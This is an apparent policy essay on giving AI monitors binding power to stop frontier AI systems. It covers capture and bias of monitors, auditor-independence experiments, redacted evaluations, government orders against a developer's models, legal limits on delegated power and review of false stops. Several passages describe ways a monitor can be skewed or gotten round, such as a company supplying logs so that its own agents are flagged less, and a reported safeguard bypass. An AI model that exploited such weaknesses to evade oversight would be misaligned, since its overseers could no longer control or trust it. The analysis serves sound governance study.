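People who understand frontier models can probably earn far more at the companies that build them than at a monitor, so many of the monitor's staff will hope to move to those companies. In a 2018 study of the US patent office, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A compulsory waiting period before such moves would help, though it might discourage good people from joining the monitor.

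Governments can put political pressure on the monitor's operator by replacing its director or cutting its budget. Officials might want a critic's systems stopped, or a military supplier's left running.

An AI monitor can also depend on one of the companies it watches. Judging what agents are doing probably requires a leading model, which one of the ten companies may have made. That company could alter the model, raise its price or withdraw it. Even if it did none of this, the model might judge the company's own agents too leniently, because similar training had led both to treat the same conduct as normal.

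The monitor could protect itself by running a fixed copy of the model on its own machines. This seems feasible, since Anthropic has no access to its models once the US military has installed them in national security systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But a fixed copy falls behind the systems it watches, and each replacement includes whatever the maker has since trained into the model.

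### What a fixed rule prevents

Supporters of automatic stops can argue that these stops are less vulnerable to capture than officials are. If an official has to decide whether to stop a flagged company, a friend of the company can call and argue that the alarm is a mistake. A monitor that stops the company's system directly leaves nobody to persuade before the stop takes effect, just as no bank can talk an exchange out of a market-wide halt.

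A fixed rule also makes it harder for an official to use the monitor to punish a company, because the monitor can stop the company's systems only if something in the company's logs meets the trigger.

Favouritism is also easier to prove in a monitor than in an official, whose judgement can't be rerun. An investigator can run old logs through the same version of the monitor, several times if its verdicts vary, and compare the results with what happened at the time.

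These are real advantages during an emergency. But people still have to set the threshold, supply the data, approve updates and grant exemptions, and a company can lobby them months before an alarm.

Any broker can see the effect when exchanges change a circuit breaker's thresholds. But an AI monitor may combine thousands of learned weights, and hardly anyone outside could tell which company a change to those weights favours.

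A company can gain an advantage without asking for a favour, just by being helpful. Suppose one of the ten gives the monitor's developers a large collection of its harmless logs, and the monitor learns to recognise that company's style of work. The false-alarm rate for that company falls from 0.1% to 0.02% of hourly checks, while the rate for the other nine stays the same. The helpful company would then have fewer than two false stops a year, and each of the others would have almost nine. If a stop costs $10 million, the helpful company would lose about $70 million a year less than each of the others.

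The yearly revision of definitions under the AI Kill Switch Act would keep the law current but also give companies a chance to lobby each year. A monitor might need an update every few weeks, and each update could give companies another opportunity to influence it.

Exemptions favour companies that can afford to ask for them. Under a reasonable-sounding exemption for authorised security exercises, a large company's lawyers may get half of its research covered, while a small company doesn't know it can apply.

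Moving the influence to an earlier stage is still an improvement if rivals and the public can see it there. Before each update, the body that runs the monitor could run the previous year's logs through the new version and publish how many times it would have stopped each company's systems. If one company's total fell by half and the others' did not, the body would have to explain why.

### Too few false stops, or too many

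The number of false stops people will accept affects who gains influence over the monitor. The monitor in the example causes about 88 false stops a year.

Suppose the public will accept only ten false stops a year. The monitor's alarm threshold then has to rise until only about 0.011% of harmless checks set off an alarm, and the monitor will catch fewer real dangers. If it catches 60% of them instead of 95%, it will miss an average of 0.8 a year. If each stop costs $10 million and each disaster costs $1 billion, the total annual cost falls only slightly, from about $1 billion to $0.9 billion. But the companies save nearly $800 million a year on stops, while the people who suffer the disasters lose another $700 million.

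The companies would also have better evidence. They could show when each false stop happened, what it cost and which customers it angered, while few people would trace a missed danger to a threshold that somebody raised two years earlier. If every false stop counts as a scandal, each one gives the companies a new reason to ask for a higher threshold, and they employ most of the experts who can argue about it.

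Accepting all 88 false stops creates a different problem, because each company has almost nine a year and will want a way to lift them quickly. Suppose three of the ten companies are well connected enough to get every stop lifted with a telephone call, while the other seven keep being stopped. The three avoid about 26 false stops a year and save roughly $270 million, but they also get justified stops lifted, which exposes everyone to an expected loss of about $570 million.

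The official who answers those calls would be hard to catch. Only 2% of the alarms are true, so someone who lifts every stop without looking is right 98 times out of 100.

A more accurate monitor would ease both problems, and so would requiring two monitors to agree, provided they don't make the same errors. Less disruptive interventions also help, because a company that has only been slowed down has less reason to ask for special treatment. If there must be an override, it should be open to every company on the same published terms, a randomly chosen reviewer should decide each request, and the body should later publish the request and its outcome.

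### Paying auditors to tell the truth in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep an outside checker honest comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, each factory with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its emissions and report to the state regulator.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then remeasured some of the chimneys and drains the auditors had measured. In the second year, the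 auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' reports were mostly false. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully where the factory wasn't choosing and paying them. The factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut the most.

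The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment, for example, might have little effect without the repeat measurements.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a later experiment by the same four economists, gives a reason not to remove all judgement. They doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat factories, choosing the extra visits at random, and compliance barely improved. They estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials had a good idea of which factories polluted most. For an AI monitor, this suggests choosing the checkers at random but letting them decide where to look.

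### Who would choose and pay AI auditors

Several American proposals would create a profession of AI auditors, and most let the company choose its auditor. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a bill to create a seven-member state commission that would write voluntary standards for AI audits. The commission would also set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors qualified to judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. The bill depended on a companion bill, AB 1405, which would create a register of auditors and was still in a Senate committee in July 2026.

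SB 813 addresses some of the ways capture could happen. The commission would decide when to suspend an auditor over a conflict of interest or a misleading report. Verification organisations would have to show that they can manage conflicts of interest. The bill's first version had the governor appoint five of the seven commissioners. The advocacy group Encode objected that this might give one branch of government undue influence, and the bill's author agreed to give one appointment to each house of the legislature. The governor would still appoint four, including both representatives of AI businesses.

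SB 813 includes none of the changes tested in Gujarat. It does not assign auditors at random, pay them centrally, or have anyone recheck a sample of their work. It lists reasons to remove a dishonest auditor but provides no routine way to find one.

According to the committee, a bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a federal draft would require them to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. Anthropic has proposed funding evaluators with government money or a pooled fund so that they are financially independent of any one developer. This proposal is the closest to Gujarat's central payment, but if AI companies paid into the pool, evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole.

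The policy analyst Dean Ball would give private bodies a larger role. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several of them to certify developers. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and how they check compliance. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsors SB 813.

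Having several certifiers limits the damage if somebody captures one, and a government would find it harder to pressure five certifiers than a single agency. But competition for customers was also the problem in Gujarat. If certifiers had the power to stop systems, a company with nine false stops a year under a strict certifier and two under a lenient one would save $70 million a year by switching. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", but they would have to outweigh savings on that scale. It would be simpler to let companies choose their certifier for advice and have the government assign the one that can stop their systems.

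Applying the Gujarat design to AI would also be hard. Random assignment needs plenty of competent auditors, and California business groups told legislators that the AI auditing profession is "virtually non-existent". Rechecking the work is difficult too. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but someone who rechecked 1% of the hours in which the example's monitor raised no alarm would expect to find a missed danger about once in a thousand years.

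Planted tests would work better. An independent team could secretly insert 100 simulated attacks into each company's logs every year. If the monitor caught 95 at each of nine companies but only 70 at the tenth, chance couldn't explain the gap. The team could also check whether the monitor's risk scores at one company cluster just below the threshold, as the readings in Gujarat clustered just below the limit.

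### METR's missing evidence

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had unusually close access to Anthropic in 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and says METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk.

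Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that might speed up other AI developers. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that some of what the company knows could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative to publishing everything, and says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

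Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

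METR's published work does not look like that of a captured evaluator. METR (2026) said in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

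Anthropic also seems to have little financial leverage over METR. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It took no payment for the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it accepted free tokens (units of model use) from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. In this small way, METR relied on a product of the company it was evaluating.

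The weak point is that outsiders cannot see the hidden evidence, so they cannot tell whether METR read it correctly or whether Anthropic removed only what was dangerous to publish. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that when evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge their work, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

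If METR could order Anthropic to stop, the same redactions would do more harm. Rivals would not know whether they had to stop for similar conduct, and the public could not check whether a decision not to order a stop was honest. But the full evidence could be checked without being made public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report but suggests that Congress subpoena the unredacted version. A law that created a binding monitor could give a court or a second evaluator access to the full evidence from the start, and forbid companies to withdraw that access.

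### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic has also come under political pressure. In autumn 2025, the US Department of Defense asked the company to permit every lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use an emergency law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

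Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth named it a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

The government said that military decisions belong to the military and that no supplier should hold a veto over them. Its lawyers said the government could no longer trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models because of the company's increasingly hostile statements in the press. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, that Claude was not reliable enough for the two banned uses, and that it had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

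On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. By then the government had also backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but noted that it had kept negotiating a contract with the company it portrayed as a saboteur.

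A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough reason to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). He held that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology and had acted within the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

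In April, the same court had declined to suspend the designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, Press Rundown reported.

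Both rulings can stand because the two designations rest on different laws. A company that suspects a political motive therefore can't be sure a court will agree, even on much the same facts. It may also wait a long time for a final judgment. Lin had already ruled for Anthropic on March 26, within a month of the president's order, according to the Washington Examiner, but her final judgment took another five months.

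Neither designation shut Claude down, and no monitor was involved. But Hegseth's deadline would have been far more threatening if he could also have ordered a monitor to stop Anthropic's systems. The government in effect did stop them that June, through export controls. If the monitor could act only on an automatic trigger, Hegseth could not have ordered a stop, because a contract dispute doesn't appear in an agent's logs. He could still have pressed the monitor's director to lower the threshold for the kind of work Anthropic does.

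Governments may want the monitor to overlook things as well. In the version of Claude built for national security agencies, the monitoring gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The agencies have good reasons to keep secrets from a supplier, and would have the same reasons to ask an outside monitor for an exemption. If the monitor granted one, it could not stop some of the most dangerous uses.

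The president's February 2026 order would also have covered a monitor that a federal agency ran on Claude, so the agency would have had to find another model or stop monitoring.

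## By what right a monitor may bind others

A monitor may be accurate and free of capture and still have no right to give orders. The ten companies in the example could each accept that honest people run the monitor and still ask why they have to obey it.

There are three common justifications for letting a monitor stop other people's systems. The first is authorisation, where a law gives the monitor its power or the companies have agreed to obey it. The second is fair procedure, where a stopped company learns the reason, can reply and can get an independent review. The third is good results, where the monitor's stops prevent more harm than they cause.

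The authority to halt trading on the American stock market rests on three things: the SEC approved the rule, anyone can read it, and it mostly worked in 2020. But one of these can exist without the others. A legislature could authorise a monitor that is usually wrong, and a hacker who broke into ten companies and shut down only their dangerous agents would get good results without authorisation or a public rule.

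Fair procedure can also improve compliance. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago. He found that whether they thought the police and courts were fair affected their compliance more than fear of punishment did. Fines may matter more to a company than to a person, but a monitor also needs the company's engineers to keep complete logs and a working off-switch, and they may do this less carefully if the monitor's stops seem arbitrary.

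### Whether accuracy earns authority

Someone who relies on results alone could argue as follows:

1. The monitor recognises dangerous systems better than the companies do.
2. Obeying it prevents disasters that would otherwise happen.
3. Anyone who can prevent disasters in this way has a right to obedience.

The philosopher Joseph Raz defended something close to the third premise in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that one party normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons it already has by following the first's orders than by using its own judgement. AI companies already have good reason not to cause disasters, so a monitor that judged danger better than they do would seem to have authority over them.

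The monitor's many false alarms don't refute the first premise, because a duty engineer who ignored every alarm would usually be right but would miss every real danger. But the monitor may be better on average and still be worse in particular cases, such as a security exercise that only the company knows about. Raz's account would then give it authority only where it is better. Nobody knows whether it is better at catching the worst disasters, because it has never encountered one.

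The second premise fails if the danger moves elsewhere, if the stop comes too late, or if a warning would have been enough. OpenAI's estimate suggests that a warning would have been enough for the July break-in.

The third premise is the weakest. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund answers the argument for rule by experts with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who correctly diagnoses an infectious disease isn't allowed to lock the patient in a room, though a public health officer can do so under a law that specifies when and for how long. The doctor's skill is a good reason to consult her before using that law, but it doesn't give her the officer's power.

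Accuracy also cannot settle which monitor to obey. Suppose a second company builds an equally accurate monitor, and the two give opposite instructions about whether a hospital's agent should keep running. If accuracy were enough, both would have a right to be obeyed, but the hospital could not obey both. Someone has to choose between them, and that person's right to choose must come from something other than accuracy.

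Emergencies are a partial exception. Nobody needs permission to press the stop button when a man has fallen on an escalator, and the hacker who stopped a real attack might deserve leniency. But an emergency excuses only a single act, which the person must answer for afterwards, and doesn't justify a standing power over ten companies.

A monitor can't grant itself binding power on the basis of a good record. A good record is still a strong reason for a legislature to grant that power, and a bad one is a reason to take it away.

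### Orders from a traffic light

An AI monitor could stop other people's systems on the authority of a public body that adopted the conditions for a stop and answers for the monitor's mistakes. The monitor would need no authority of its own, just as a traffic light has none. A driver who stops at a red light is obeying the law that gives red its meaning and the city that installed the light.

If an AI monitor itself held authority, a company with a grievance would have nobody to hold responsible. A philosopher might still say that a sufficiently good AI could hold it, because Raz's definition doesn't require an authority to be human. In practice, people who hold public power can lose their jobs, give evidence in court and have their decisions overturned, and the bodies they work for can pay damages. A monitor can't lose a career or pay anyone, and the reasons it gives for a stop may not be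 the ones that produced it.

The comparison with a traffic light becomes less convincing as the monitor uses more judgement. A light follows a programme that an engineer can print out, but a monitor that weighs thousands of signs may stop a system for a reason no official had considered. The officials would still be responsible for choosing the monitor, but it would be hard to argue that they had decided on that particular stop.

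### What a public body may hand over

Courts have dealt with a similar difficulty when public bodies delegate their powers. In the 1950s, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, let two private bodies run a compulsory levy on scrap metal. Meroni, a steelmaker, contested its bill, and in 1958 the Court of Justice annulled the demand because the High Authority had delegated too much power. The Court held that a public body may delegate "clearly defined executive powers", which a court can check against set criteria, but not discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. The delegate must also meet the duties the public body would have had, such as giving reasons.

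The same court's 2014 ruling on short selling shows that quite drastic powers can pass this test. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. EU law lets ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, restrict the practice in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then a member, argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The court disagreed because the law tightly limits the power. ESMA may act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national regulators haven't dealt with adequately. It must consult other authorities, and a restriction lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it.

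The distinction applies well to AI monitors, although neither case involved an AI and ESMA, unlike the Brussels scrap bodies, is a public agency. A monitor that stops any model in training as soon as it reaches the internet exercises a clearly defined power, while one told to stop "dangerous" agents makes policy whenever it decides what counts as dangerous.

The U.S. Supreme Court puts more weight on who makes the final decision. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for poor and rural Americans, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the telecom companies' expected revenues. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these figures to set the share of revenue that each telecom company must pay, which was 25.2% in early 2022. The challengers argued that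 the FCC had in effect let a private company set the rate.

The court rejected this by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates. Anyone the company has wronged can ask the FCC to look at the matter afresh. The challengers called the FCC's approval a rubber stamp, but the court held it was enough that the estimates could not take effect without that approval, "regardless of how freely given". The court contrasted this arrangement with a law it had struck down in 1936, which let some coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors.

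By this reasoning, a private monitor could recommend stops to an official, even if the official agreed every time. Letting the monitor stop systems directly would be harder to defend, because the stop would take effect before anyone approved it. An agency might answer that it approved every such stop in advance when it adopted the trigger. That argument is convincing for a simple trigger but much less convincing for a monitor's general judgement. A monitor controlled by the largest AI company would look uncomfortably like the coal producers. An agency that ran the monitor itself would avoid the rule on private bodies, but Congress would still have to set out the policy and the limits of the power.

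In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a low credit score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, the score is itself the decision, even though the bank formally makes it. A woman had failed to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it weighted the components, and said that its customers made the decisions. She brought the case under EU data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing.

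Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the refusal. The agency wouldn't count as having decided anything, and the bank wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. National law can permit such automated decisions, but only with safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene, to put one's own case and to challenge the result.

The right belongs to people, so the ten companies could not rely on it, though a customer whose account the monitor blocked might. The reasoning still helps with a stop at 3 a.m. A tired official who approves every alarm has the last word under the American test, but in practice the monitor decides. It is less clear how often an official must disagree before the decision counts as the official's. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, notes that the ruling relied on the German court's account of how heavily banks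 draw on the scores.

### An outside authority that power companies obey

North America's electricity grid already has outside authorities that can give companies binding orders. A reliability coordinator watches the grid across a region that many companies share. Its staff can order a company to change a power plant's output, take a line out of service or, as a last resort, cut off customers.

Under the industry's mandatory standards, the company must comply unless the order is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it can't comply, it has to tell the coordinator. It cannot refuse on the grounds that it thinks the order is mistaken or expensive.

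The standards became mandatory after the blackout of August 14, 2003, which left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. An Ohio utility, FirstEnergy, hadn't realised that its lines were failing, partly because its alarm software had stopped working. The official investigation concluded that promptly cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout. In 2005, Congress authorised binding standards that the federal energy regulator approves and can enforce with fines.

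The coordinators therefore have a clear legal basis, and the companies know in advance on what grounds they may refuse. The coordinators' job is also easier than an AI monitor's. They can measure the voltage and flow on a line, and trained people give the orders, usually to other trained people who can object at once. Even so, coordinators sometimes fail. The regional coordinator's own analysis software was not working for much of the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. Some coordinators also belong to a large utility in the region, so they are not outsiders.

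An AI law could borrow the narrow grounds for refusal. A company might be allowed to refuse a full stop that would endanger patients, if it said so immediately and restricted the system another way. If the monitor can stop systems directly, the company has no chance to refuse, so it would have to register beforehand any system that would be dangerous to stop. Somebody would then have to check that it had registered only those systems.

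### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The agency had legal authority to investigate fraud and impose penalties, and the problem was mainly its procedure.

The software, called MiDAS, compared people's benefit claims with employers' records. In some cases it spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so that someone who had lost a job halfway through seemed to have worked while claiming. It then sent questionnaires. Many people never saw theirs because it went to an online account they had stopped using. If someone didn't reply within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, and the state collected it by taking wages and tax refunds.

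The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the software had made alone and reversed 93% of them. Many of the findings that involved staff were also wrong. In 2022, Michigan's highest court confirmed that the victims could seek damages from the state, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

The procedure also hid how bad the results were. People who never hear of an accusation can't contest it, and an agency that receives few challenges may conclude that its software is accurate. This is a further problem for the argument that accuracy alone gives a monitor authority, because challenges from the people it stops are one of the main ways to find out how accurate it is.

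AI companies can defend themselves much better than unemployed workers can, and would certainly notice if their models stopped. But the monitor might also block individual users or small firms, who could easily end up in the same position as those workers.

### The order of June 12, 2026

The US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest case to a binding outside stop of a frontier model. It did not involve an AI monitor, but all three grounds were in dispute.

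The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the models' release. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access the models. The requirement applied "until further notice", and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check users' nationality, Americans lost access too.

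In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible way around the model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic disputed the danger and argued that if this were reason enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release a new one, but it obeyed the directive. It also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process, defined by statute and based on technical facts.

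The government gave more than one reason. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, instead stressed the bypass. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that it could help make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had some warning and a chance to respond before the letter came.

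Both accounts could be partly true, but outsiders cannot check them because the government did not publish its evidence. Publishing a working bypass would have helped attackers, but that was no reason to withhold it from Anthropic, which already had the model and had to fix the flaw.

The legal authority was uncertain too. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security, a legal website, reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips bound for China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers this legal basis plausible. But a user abroad who sends a question to Fable never receives the model's weights, and the law has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently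 because members thought existing law didn't cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered every foreign national. The essay also notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The government might reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. But the regulations don't treat technology as released merely because someone could gain access to it.

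Other departments did not have to agree to the order either. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

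The department lifted the controls in stages, first letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By then, Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on standards for releasing such models. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. General access returned on July 1, with the new classifier in place.

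The word "now" suggests that the repair made the difference, and it is sensible to make a restart depend on a repair. But Anthropic did not know at the start what repair would be enough and had to find out by negotiating with the department that had stopped it. Its promises about future models also went beyond fixing the reported fault.

The order's results are hard to judge because nobody has shown that it prevented an attack, and it would be difficult to show that it didn't. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. If those models were as dangerous as the two it stopped, the order achieved little, and if they weren't, the government should have been able to explain the difference.

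Rozenshtein concludes that Congress must set standards and a process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. A law called a "kill switch" act would not be enough by itself. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the switches that lawmakers want, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. They cite a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused, which may help to pass a law but doesn't settle those questions.

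Voluntary agreement has become harder to recognise since June, when the president's executive order asked developers to share frontier models with the government before release, without requiring it. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models, S&P Global reports. A company that signs up after hearing this has agreed only in a weak sense. It also may not know what it is agreeing to. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government still hadn't published the framework in October, which left it unclear which models were covered.

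### A hearing before the stop or a review after it

American courts usually expect the government to hear people before it takes something important from them, but they allow exceptions. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court said to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much an earlier hearing would help, and how much it would burden the public.

In 1908, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Chicago did not have to give an owner a hearing before seizing poultry that inspectors thought was rotten, since the owner could sue afterwards. In 1981, it upheld a law that lets inspectors close a dangerous coal mine at once, though the closure order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a hearing at or near the mine.

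Holding a hearing before acting on the 3 a.m. alarm would defeat the purpose, because agents that are collecting passwords can use them during the hearing. Stopping the agents first and reviewing the decision quickly afterward makes more sense. The June order is different because the government was worried about what people might do with a model and knew of no attack in progress. A confidential hearing over the weekend might have revealed that the order would cut off Americans too, and the two sides could have discussed a narrower restriction. The government could answer that a bypass may spread within hours once a few people know of it. If so, it could have imposed a three-day stop and held the hearing during that time.

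A review has to be quick to be worth much. In the example, a stop is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $21 million. If a stopped company loses $1 million an hour, the average stop must end within about 21 hours. A review that takes a week would cost $168 million, and the monitor would do more harm than good even if every verdict were correct. The first answer to a petition under the AI Kill Switch Act could take a week.

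The reviewer should not be the person or body that ordered the stop, and should be on duty at night. To judge the alarm, the reviewer needs the logs the monitor read, the exact version of the monitor and its trigger, and the time of each step. The company needs a reason specific enough to answer. If it is told that "agents collected 40 passwords for machines outside their task between 2 and 3 a.m.", it can produce its authorisation if this was a security exercise. "Unusual activity" is too vague to answer in this way.

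Every stop should also have an end date. The June order had none, so Anthropic's models could not return until the government acted. If a stop expires unless renewed, the government has to keep justifying it. An automatic expiry could release a dangerous system, though, if officials missed a deadline. ESMA's three months and the mining law's 30 days leave plenty of time to renew. For an AI stop that might last only a day, it would be safer to require the reviewer to decide by the deadline and to fine the monitoring body for each hour of delay.

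### Who compensates a company for a false stop

A monitor may be right to stop a system on the available evidence, but if the alarm was false, there is still a question of who should bear the cost. A government can usually restrict a dangerous activity without compensating its operators for lost profits. The case for compensation is stronger when a company has done nothing wrong and was stopped for everyone else's benefit.

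When bird flu reaches an American poultry farm, the government has the flock killed and pays the farmer for the birds destroyed. It doesn't pay for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early receives more. An AI compensation scheme could likewise pay more to a company that reported its own problem and kept complete logs, and nothing to one that hid its logs.

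Compensating companies $10 million for each of the 88 false stops in the example would cost $880 million a year. If the ten companies shared this equally, each would pay $88 million into a fund. A company with an average number of false stops would get back about what it paid in, so the fund would mostly protect those that had an unusually bad year. If the fund paid slightly less than the full loss, each company would still have a reason to avoid conduct that looks like an attack.

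Compensation for false stops shouldn't come out of the monitor's own budget. A monitor that pays for every false stop but not for missed dangers has a reason to raise its threshold until it hardly stops anything. With a separate fund, its overseers could still hold it accountable for the number of false stops without threatening staff salaries.

Customers are harder to compensate because they are numerous and their losses vary. In June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal judge to overturn the order against Anthropic, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, much faster than such a case normally moves. A customer with a real loss may therefore need a simple claim to a fixed payment, because a lawsuit against the order could be pointless by the time a judge hears it.

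### Consent across borders

A law that authorises a monitor in one country doesn't bind people in another, but they may still be affected when the monitor stops a system. When Mythos 5 became unavailable in June, American allies who had used it for cyber defence also lost access, according to Axios. They couldn't vote for the government that made the decision, and an American court might not hear their complaint.

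The tsunami centre in Honolulu avoids this problem by giving only advice. A monitor that gives orders could get consent through a treaty. EU members agreed to common institutions, which is why ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, could overrule the British financial regulator while Britain was a member. But a treaty takes years to negotiate, and the countries with the most advanced AI companies might refuse to let anyone else stop those companies' systems.

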